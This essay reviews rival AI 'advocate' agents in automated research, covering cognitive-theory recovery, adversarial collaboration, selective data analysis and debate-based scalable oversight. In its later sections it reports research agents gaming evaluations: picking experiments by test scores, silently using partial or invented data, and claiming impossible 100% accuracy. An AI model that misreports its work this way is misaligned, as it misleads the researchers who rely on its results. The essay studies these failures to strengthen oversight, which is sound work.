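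For two equally likely hypotheses, the expected information gain from an experiment equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, so a large divergence is the reason to run the experiment. Chang and Chang instead used this divergence to decide when to make debating agents less contentious.

An agent could try to get its experiment chosen by making its program more confident. With predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, the expected gain rises to 0.92 bits. This is risky, because a single response in the wrong direction then counts 99 to 1 against the program instead of 4 to 1.

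A more serious weakness is that the calculation counts only the surprises that one of the hypotheses predicts. In the Linda study, such a calculation would have scored the wording "who are" near zero, because Kahneman and Hertwig predicted the same result for it. Yet the result for that wording surprised both men and led them to look for what they had missed. An operator might therefore reserve part of the budget for conditions for which the advocates predict the same result.

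### Recovering a known theory

To test their system, Chandramouli and colleagues generated artificial data from one of the three theories at a time and checked whether the system identified that theory. They also replaced some of the responses with random ones, varying the share from none to 40%.

Chandramouli and colleagues found that the system identified all three theories every time when no responses were random. With random responses added, it still identified GCM at every noise level and did well with SUSTAIN at all but the highest. But its performance with RULEX fell quickly, and it could no longer recover the theory when more than 10% of responses were random. RULEX's margin over its main competitor became negative, meaning the system favoured a wrong theory.

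Noise alone is unlikely to explain this. With 10% random responses, predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.77 and 0.23, and the expected information gain from each response falls only from 0.28 to 0.22 bits. The system also tolerated far more noise when the data came from GCM. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo is better at writing programs in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN. A person who follows a rule but sometimes answers at random may also look much like someone who judges by similarity, since both give mixed answers to the same item. Better programs would help with the first problem, and better experiments with the second.

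The trial was also easy in some respects. A known model generated the data, so one of the competing theories was always true, which researchers can't assume when they study real people. Chandramouli and colleagues report no run without rival agents. A single neutral agent might have proposed equally good experiments, so we can't tell from their results what the rivalry contributed.

### Rival advocates or one neutral designer

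A later system by an overlapping team, AutoCog, provides a first measurement. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, studied how people choose between two products that several experts have rated. Each participant knows how accurate each expert is. Three standard theories describe what people might do with the ratings:

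- In Take-the-Best, they follow the most accurate expert who rates the products differently.
- In Tallying, they count the experts on each side.
- In the weighted-additive strategy, they add up the ratings, giving more weight to the more accurate experts.

AutoCog starts with two theories and gives each an advocate. Each advocate proposes an experiment that should favor its theory and a statistic to measure the advantage. The software then simulates 25 participants under each theory. It accepts the proposal if the statistic separates the two groups at p < 0.01 and otherwise asks for another attempt. If all attempts fail, it uses the last one. Once the data are in, it scores both theories on both experiments, so neither advocate can limit its theory to tests it chose itself. A single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fills every role, including both advocates.

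In a control condition, the researchers removed the advocacy. They told the agent designing the experiment that it had no stake in either theory and should find the design that would best distinguish them. They compared the two sets of instructions on simulated data from three strategies, with three runs each.

The advocates' designs separated the theories no better than the neutral agent's. AutoCog also recovered two of the strategies, Take-the-Best and its opposite, Take-the-Worst, equally well with either kind of designer. The third strategy was perseveration, in which people repeat their previous choice whatever the products are like. AutoCog recovered it in all three runs with advocates and in none of the three with the neutral designer. If the instructions made no difference, three successes in six runs would still all fall in the same group one time in ten, so this result could easily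 be luck.

This comparison comes close to testing the main question about assigned advocacy, because one agent had an assigned side and the other didn't, while the model and task were the same. With three runs per condition, it could have detected only a very large difference. It also tested just one part of the advocate's job, since in both conditions two theories competed and the system revised the weaker one.

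Having a designer of either kind mattered more. When Jagadish and colleagues replaced the proposals with random experiments, AutoCog still recovered Take-the-Best in all three runs, but it never recovered perseveration or Take-the-Worst. The random experiments were also not checked to ensure that the two theories made different predictions, which may explain some of this loss.

The team also tested a fixed measure, using a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence both to accept designs and to score theories instead of letting the agents propose a statistic for each experiment. Again AutoCog recovered only Take-the-Best. A fixed measure determines in advance which differences in behaviour count, so it can't distinguish two theories that differ only in other ways. Expected information gain has the same limitation, because someone has to decide what counts as a result before calculating it.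 For example, a record of only the percentage of people who chose each product can't distinguish people who repeat their last choice from people who alternate.

### What happened with human participants

Jagadish and colleagues then ran AutoCog on people recruited online, in two runs of ten experiments with 25 participants each. In the first run, experts rated products only 0 or 1. AutoCog started from Take-the-Best and the weighted-additive strategy, and the best theory it arrived at gives each expert the weight

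w = v^γ,

where v is the expert's accuracy and γ varies from person to person. When γ is 0, all experts count equally, which is Tallying. When γ is 1, the result is the weighted-additive strategy. When γ is 10 and the experts' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights are 0.349, 0.107, 0.028 and 0.006. The best expert then outweighs the other three together, as in Take-the-Best.

The dispute ended with a new theory that incorporated both starting theories and a third. To see whether it was more than a flexible summary of the data, the researchers applied it to an older experiment by another team. Its predictions had a mean squared error of 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the weighted-additive strategy and 0.076 for Take-the-Best.

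In the second run, experts could give higher ratings, and AutoCog discarded both starting theories within two cycles and ended with two new ones. According to one, each additional point matters less as the rating rises, so the step from 0 to 1 counts for more than the step from 4 to 5. According to the other, people only consider whether a rating is good enough. The two theories had equal error. After plotting their predictions, the researchers preferred the theory of diminishing returns because the other more often predicted that people would split about evenly.

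They tested this choice in a preregistered study with 150 new participants. People's choices matched the theory of diminishing returns 26 to 36 percentage points more often than they matched any of the three standard strategies. When one product had a one-point advantage at the low end of the scale and the other had the same advantage at the high end, people chose the first 58% of the time. Support was weaker for a third prediction, that moving all the ratings up the scale would weaken people's preferences. The share choosing the expected product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

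These results are good evidence against the standard strategies. But the researchers did not test the theory of diminishing returns directly against the "good enough" theory, which had done equally well in the last cycle. An advocate for the "good enough" theory would have had an obvious reason to ask for that test.

### Language models in a dispute between committed scientists

Language models have also assisted scientists who already disagreed. One such dispute began when Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022), in *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, argued that people notice members of minorities more readily and so overestimate their number. In one experiment, White American participants estimated the shares of Black and White faces in a display. They overestimated whichever group was in the minority, but by more when that group was Black. Kardosh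 and colleagues attributed the difference to participants' knowledge that Black people are a minority in American society.

Four vision researchers in Utrecht offered a different explanation in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* (Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues, 2022). The faces had appeared on a white background, where darker faces stand out more. They repeated the experiment with white and black backgrounds and found that the pattern depended on the background. They then replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs, which carry no social meaning, and found a similar pattern. The original team responded with a letter, *Reply To Gayet Et Al* (Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin, 2022), and the matter remained open.

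Members of both camps then joined an adversarial collaboration led by Barbara Mellers, the arbiter of the Linda study. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the competing claims, organise them and draft experiments that might decide between them. The human collaborators refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces in the display and the ethnicity of the participants' communities.

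Arithmetic shows why varying both helps. Suppose darker faces stand out visually, adding v points to the overestimate when they are the minority in the display, and a group's being a minority in the participant's own community adds s points. In a mostly White community, participants would overestimate a Black minority by v + s points more than a White minority, and the original experiment could not separate the two parts. In a mostly Black community, the difference would be v − s. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 2s, with the visual effect canceling out if it is equally strong in both communities.

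People again overestimated minorities in the displays, and they did so more when the same group was a minority in their community. This supports the social effect that Gayet and colleagues had questioned. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses, which the consciousness researchers had not done.

Mellers and colleagues state that they did not compare their method with ordinary adversarial collaboration, so it is unclear how much credit the language models deserve for this. The dispute was also narrower than the one about consciousness, and both sides could accept a social effect without giving up a general theory. The models mostly assisted, though the paper suggests that they can also make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. The opposition came from human researchers. Gayet and colleagues thought the published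 conclusion was wrong, so years before the collaboration they had identified the problem with the background and run their own experiments on nearly 400 participants.

### Choosing the program and proposing the test

An advocate committed to RULEX would have challenged the simulations in which it lost. If GeCCo wrote poor RULEX programs, the experiments tested those programs and not the theory. Many different programs can be presented as versions of one verbal theory, and the choice among them may decide the contest before any data exist.

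Software can check whether a program runs and predicts the data, but AutoCog doesn't check whether the program matches its verbal description. Jagadish and colleagues call this an unsolved problem for the field. An assigned advocate could compare the two line by line and object when, for example, a program meant to memorise exceptions only raises the chance of a random answer. The advocate would need some persistence and knowledge of the theory, but it wouldn't have to believe the theory. However, an advocate may accept a poor program of its assigned theory because its prior favours the rival. To guard against this, a separate agent could write a second program from the same description, and the advocates would have to explain any difference between the two programs' predictions.

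The system can also select only from experiments that someone has proposed. Nobody could have calculated the expected information gain of a black background until someone suspected that the background mattered. The same is true of Palmer's stain. An advocate who thinks a result is an artefact of the method has a reason to look for experiments like these. An instruction can give an agent the same reason, if the agent knows enough to act on it.

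The instruction may not require an opponent. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) describes SynAgent, a system that controls automated laboratory equipment and tries to falsify its own hypotheses. It does this because, according to the paper, language-model agents tend to trust their prior knowledge too much and cling to early successes. The paper also warns that prior knowledge can enter through the analysis tools that agents write for themselves, and recommends that human researchers or separate validation agents review those tools. An opponent is well placed to do that review, because a biased tool may make it lose the contest.

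### Rescuing a theory with added assumptions

A theory predicts an experimental result only when combined with further assumptions, for instance about what participants attend to. When a prediction fails, the advocate can blame one of those assumptions and replace it, as Dehaene did when he attributed the missing burst of brain activity to wandering minds. Sometimes the advocate is right to do this, since a good theory can fail a test because of a badly stained sample. But an advocate that can always add another assumption never has to concede that its theory is wrong.

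The insects show how much a rescue can change. Suppose ten people classify the striped insect and only two put it in the long-legged family. GCM had predicted 0.8 and RULEX 0.2, so the odds are now

(0.2² × 0.8⁸) / (0.8² × 0.2⁸) = 4⁶ = 4,096

to 1 in favour of RULEX, if they were even before. The advocate for GCM then adds an assumption: people may attend so closely to the legs that they hardly notice the stripes. How closely they attend is unknown, so the revised program allows any probability from 0 to 1.

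If the advocate may choose the value that fits best, it will choose 0.2, and the two theories are tied. The defeat has disappeared. A fairer calculation averages over all the values that the new assumption allowed. With every probability between 0 and 1 equally likely in advance, the chance of these ten responses in their particular order is

∫₀¹ p²(1 − p)⁸ dp = 1/495, or about 0.0020.

RULEX assigned the same responses a probability of about 0.0067, so the evidence still favors it, but only by 3.3 to 1. The averaging penalizes GCM for its flexibility, because the revised program would have fit nearly any result. Even so, one added assumption has removed most of the evidence against GCM.

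Both automated systems permit rescues of this kind. Chandramouli and colleagues' system lets agents change parameters and secondary claims after each result, and the paper mentions no penalty for doing so. AutoCog is stricter in some ways. It keeps a revised theory only if the revision reduces the average error over all the experiments so far, so an advocate can't repair the latest failure by spoiling earlier successes. It also draws each parameter at random from a declared range instead of fitting it to the data. The revised GCM program would then predict 50% on average, which is still too high. But the agent that rewrites the program also declares the range after seeing the results, so it could narrow the range until the prediction came close to 20%. AutoCog has no reward for simplicity that would discourage this.

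An agent that concedes easily may give up a theory that deserved rescuing. Instructing it to defend the theory might correct that, but the agent can then produce new assumptions very quickly and has no reputation to lose if they are far-fetched. An arbiter could therefore accept an added assumption only if it comes with a new prediction that the rival disputes. Kahneman met this condition in the Linda study by proposing a test along with his new explanation. For example, the advocate for GCM could predict that brighter stripes will lead more people to put the insect in the long-legged family, while the advocate for RULEX predicts no change. Software would register both predictions as numbers, and the next experiment could again count against the revised theory.

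## Rival agents as a check on research done by agents

Researchers can protect a theory after a contrary result by adding assumptions. An agent that does its own research can protect a claim more easily by trying many analyses and reporting only the one most favorable to the claim.

Suppose an agent claims that its new method for training a language model beats the standard method (the baseline). It reports that models trained with the new method answer 74% of test questions correctly, compared with 72% for the baseline. (All figures here are invented.) It doesn't mention that it tried 40 settings for the new method and only 5 for the baseline, and kept the best test score for each. Training involves chance, so scores vary even when the settings stay the same. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 40 will on average be 2.16 points above the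 mean, and the best of 5 only 1.16 points. The new method would then seem about 1 point better on average even if neither the method nor the settings made any difference.

To avoid this, machine-learning researchers normally compare settings on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that can carry out machine-learning research without human help, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In both, the component that picks the most promising experiment has access to the test scores. The researchers gave it sets of five experiments ranked from best to worst on every score, then reversed only the test scores. The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment that ranked first originally in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. In 49% of trials after the reversal, it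 picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's rate of picking the original top experiment fell less, from 78.5% to 43.5%.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on test data. But both sometimes used only part of the data they were given, or made up their own, without disclosing this in the papers they wrote. The researchers had added random errors to the data that limited the accuracy achievable without cheating to 70% or 80%, yet The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs.

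### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that selective analysis is a greater danger in empirical science than in programming. A coding agent can run its program against tests, and each failure rules out a wrong program. An agent that analyses an existing health survey has no such test. It can change which people it includes, which variables it adjusts for and how it defines the outcome, and each change adds another plausible explanation without ruling any out. Only new measurements from experiments, controls and replications can rule explanations out.

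Fa and Culjak conclude that an agent's findings should count as hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. Each finding should also come with the best available attempt to refute it. Journals could not demand this when refutation took a researcher weeks, but an agent that produces analyses with almost no human effort can produce attempted refutations just as easily. Machine learning suits this standard well because the agent can run the decisive experiment itself.

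To illustrate the problem, they gave two agents the same American survey data on vitamin D and depression. One agent had to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods, but their results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent reported a change of −0.045 points on a depression scale per 10 units of vitamin D, or −0.0045 per unit. The second reported +0.0005 per unit, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. The first agent's estimate lies inside that interval, so the second analysis doesn't rule it out. An agent told to find no relationship can succeed by being imprecise, and a rival assigned to deny the training method's gain could do the same by asking for too few runs.

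These agents were told to reach a particular result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether a stated belief is enough to influence an agent's result. Each agent received a short paragraph expressing one side of a scientific dispute, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The study covered four disputes, with 20 agents on each side.

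Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results in all four disputes. On immigration, the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and diverged further when they chose a final model. A reviewing model found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and most of the human experts who judged a sample of 40 reports approved 31 of them. The gap remained when the researchers fixed in advance which quantity the agents should estimate.

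Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with people's attitudes. The gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not vanish, so opposing agents can disagree even when the data contain no real relationship. An operator could first run two advocates on shuffled data to see how much disagreement their roles alone produce.

A stated belief mattered less in other experiments. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, put the same immigration question to newer models, with 20 runs each of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods, but not their overall estimates or verdicts. When the researchers instead asked for findings that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. Its estimates hardly changed, but it had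 left out the rule for turning them into a verdict.

The largest of these experiments, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with five kinds of instruction. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents encouraged to search for supporting results declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents told it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. A second model checked every run for invalid methods and rejected more than half of those that sought confirmation, compared with about a fifth of the others. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the difference but did not remove it.

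Miao's agents may have been more sensitive to a belief because each had to pick one model out of 100 to report. That can't be the whole explanation, since their results had diverged before the final choice. The studies also used different models and wordings.

Telling an agent to defend a hypothesis is probably more like asking it for support than like stating a belief, so it invites selective analysis. If two advocates each analyse the data, they will tend to produce two selective analyses. They should instead propose and criticise the analysis before the data exist, and ordinary software should then run the version they agreed on. Miao and colleagues found that fixing only the quantity to be estimated leaves too much of the analysis open.

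Opposing agents can still be useful for exploring an existing dataset if the operator logs everything they try. Miao and colleagues compare a reported result t with the results T of all logged analyses that pass review, and calculate the m-value:

m = 2 · min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}.

If 200 logged comparisons of the two training methods include only 3 with a gain of at least 2 points, the m-value is 2 × 3/200, or 0.03, which places the claimed gain among the most extreme 3% of results. When Miao and colleagues applied this measure to the human teams in the immigration study, 40% of the teams' statistically significant results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. The reference set cost about $100.

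However, a low m-value only means that few analyses gave such a result, and the unusual analysis may be the right one. Among a thousand biopsies stained by Palmer's method, Warren's observation of bacteria, made using a different stain, would have been an extreme outlier.

### Testing the training method

In the training example, the agent that made the claim defends its method. A second agent receives the hypothesis that the gain comes from a larger tuning budget or from leaked test data. Suppose the new method trains on extra web text that the baseline doesn't use, and some of it may contain the test questions. If both methods used the text, a leak would probably raise both scores and explain little of the difference between them.

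The original comparison changed the method, the data and the amount of tuning together. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes an agent that does this and then credits its own method as having "merely observed a difference". To separate the explanations, the two advocates have to fix four things before anyone trains a model:

1. The tuning budget. Each method gets 40 settings from ranges that both advocates accept, and the validation score determines which setting wins. The best of the baseline's first five settings also stands in for the original, smaller budget.
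2. The seeds. A seed is a number that determines the chance elements of a training run. The advocates list ten new seeds, and software trains each winning setting with all ten and records every score.
3. The data split. Software keeps the test questions where neither agent can read them. It uses the original test set and a clean one, which people wrote after the agent had collected its web text.
4. The threshold. An average difference of at least 1 point counts as a gain.

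They then register what each hypothesis predicts. The table gives the expected gain in percentage points if one explanation accounts for all of it.

| Comparison | The method is better | The tuning budget explains the gain | Leaked data explain the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets, original test set | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal budgets, original test set | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Original budgets, clean test set | 2 | 2 | 0 |
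| Equal budgets, clean test set | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A gain of about 2 points with equal budgets and a clean test set would support the method. If the gain disappears under those conditions, the two middle comparisons show whether tuning or leakage was responsible. A gain between 0 and 2 points would suggest that more than one explanation is partly right. All three hypotheses predict the same result for the first comparison, but it is still worth making because if the gain doesn't reappear with new seeds, the agent had probably just picked a lucky score.

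The number of seeds determines how far to trust the outcome. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of

σ√(2/n).

With σ at 1 point and ten seeds, the standard error is 0.45 points. A true gain of 0 or 2 points would then land on the wrong side of the threshold about 1.3% of the time. A rival that agreed to three seeds to save money would raise the standard error to 0.82 points and the error rate to about 11%. These rates account only for random variation in training, and a small test set would add more error.

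The full check takes 80 tuning runs and 30 final runs, since both tests can use the same trained models. The original claim took only 45 runs. The full check may be impractical for a large model, and a gain on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Some checks need very little computation, such as searching the extra web text for exact copies of the test questions, though this could miss reworded ones.

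### Errors that survive the test

If both agents do their jobs, this procedure should catch unequal tuning, a lucky choice of test score and most leaks. It should also catch the hidden substitutions that Luo and colleagues found, if the rival can read the code and logs.

Now suppose that the marking program rejects any answer that doesn't end with a full stop, and that the extra web text happens to teach the model to add one. The gain then appears in all four comparisons, so the method passes and the rival has to concede both of its explanations. Yet the new model knows no more than the old one. Both advocates argued competently, but neither had a correct hypothesis.

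Two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same flaw, and even different models share many errors. A single reviewer could miss the flaw too, but an apparent victory over a rival might make people trust the false claim more. The arbiter could ask both advocates to register a probability that neither hypothesis is right. It could also set aside part of the budget for looking at the raw material. Reading 50 of the questions on which the two trained models received different marks would probably reveal the missing full stops.

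The rival may also approve a weak test. Even if each method gets forty settings, the advocate for the new method might propose ranges that exclude the baseline's best ones. A rival that has become more inclined to agree could accept those ranges. An operator can measure this risk beforehand by giving the rival a mix of sound designs and designs with planted weaknesses, and checking whether it objects only to the weak ones.

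### Who decides

The advocates shouldn't decide who has won. Software applies the threshold, and the arbiter settles disputes about the design before the run. Anyone considering the method then has to decide whether a gain of 1.2 points justifies the extra text.

Some disputes remain a matter of argument, such as whether the baseline's ranges were fair. An arbiter who rules on them has a role like the judge's in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They expected honest debaters to have an advantage because lying should be harder than refuting a lie.

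Early results were mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debates between persuasive models can help a judge find the truth. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one model arguing for an assigned answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise the consultancy result in *Confirmation bias*: as consultants became stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate. This is a reason to let a rival agent respond when an agent makes a claim.

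Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges on a wide range of tasks. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, point out that most favourable results for debate come from tasks where the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. They note that when the judge had no such disadvantage, Kenton and colleagues found that debate could do worse than letting the judge answer directly. An arbiter with access to all the code and logs is also without this disadvantage, which makes its situation less favourable to debate.

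Jiang and colleagues then tested disagreement resolution, an alternative in which the models may change sides. They used 620 difficult questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The models look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. Over up to five turns, each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and then a weaker model gives the final answer. In the debates, neither side could concede. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

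| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

After a debate, the judge did about as well as if it had chosen between the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did better on average, but so did accepting the stronger model's answer. An operator who knew from earlier tests which model was stronger would not have needed a discussion or a judge.

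The judge also contributed very little. The models came to agree on nearly every question, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of its errors must therefore have come from questions where both models had settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. With stronger judges and the first pair of models, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

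The search for a crux would suit an adversarial collaboration, but disagreement resolution would not, because one agent could simply concede. In the training example, the agents might identify the crux as whether the web text contains test questions. They should then have software search the text and run the clean test. Jiang and colleagues studied only disagreements that arose naturally and left assigned positions to future work.

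People are not obviously better judges. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 participants to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4. The researchers told participants that the model was usually right, and it answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, participants who checked the model's answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones.

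Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the earlier success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

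If hearing both sides helps mainly when the first answer is wrong, it should be most useful for claims that are often wrong, which may include results an agent has picked for their test scores. But the judge may favour the side it already believed, as seems to have happened in Carro and colleagues' debates. The judge should therefore rule on as little as possible, and any question that a feasible run could answer should be settled by experiment.

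### A single reviewer with the same budget

A rival costs money that an operator could spend on a more thorough reviewer. Fa and Culjak's proposal doesn't require a rival, since they want the agent that produced an analysis to criticise it as well. As evidence that this can work, they cite POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues (2025) that designs a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis. POPPER converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect, and then multiplies the e-values together. In that case, the product reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, however many tests the agent runs. But POPPER works only with existing databases, so it cannot order a new experiment.

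Luo and colleagues asked a single reviewing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify a balanced set of research projects as sound or flawed. It was right 51.4% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it had the logs and code. Its accuracy on leaked test data rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. The researchers had planted the leaks by hand, so real ones may be harder to find. A rival agent that sees only the finished paper would presumably do little better than guessing.

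With full access, the reviewer caught 78.3% of the flaws but also flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If one project in five were flawed, about three in five of its flags would be false. A rival pair might improve on this by turning each suspicion into a test with registered predictions. A single reviewer could ask for the same test, however, so any advantage of the pair would have to come from better objections or better test designs.

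A controlled comparison would give a single reviewer and a rival pair the same model, logs, code, and total budget for text and training runs. Both would also need the same hints. A rival assigned to argue that leaked data or unequal tuning explains a result already knows where to look, and a reviewer without those hints would be at a disadvantage unrelated to rivalry. A third group of two reviewers who never talk to each other would show whether a second opinion is enough without rivalry.

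The claims would have to include sound claims, claims with the suspected flaws, and claims with flaws that nobody had mentioned, like the missing full stops. The researchers would then record how many flaws each arrangement caught, how many false alarms it raised, whether its proposed test could have distinguished between the explanations, and whether its final verdict was right. If a single reviewer catches 78% of flawed claims and a pair catches 88%, the study would need about 220 flawed claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

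Luo and colleagues had enough projects for such a study but no rival pair. Jagadish and colleagues compared assigned advocates with a neutral agent, but only as designers of psychology experiments and with three runs per condition. The third group matters because Jiang and colleagues found that two models advising separately, without communicating, helped the judge more than two that debated.
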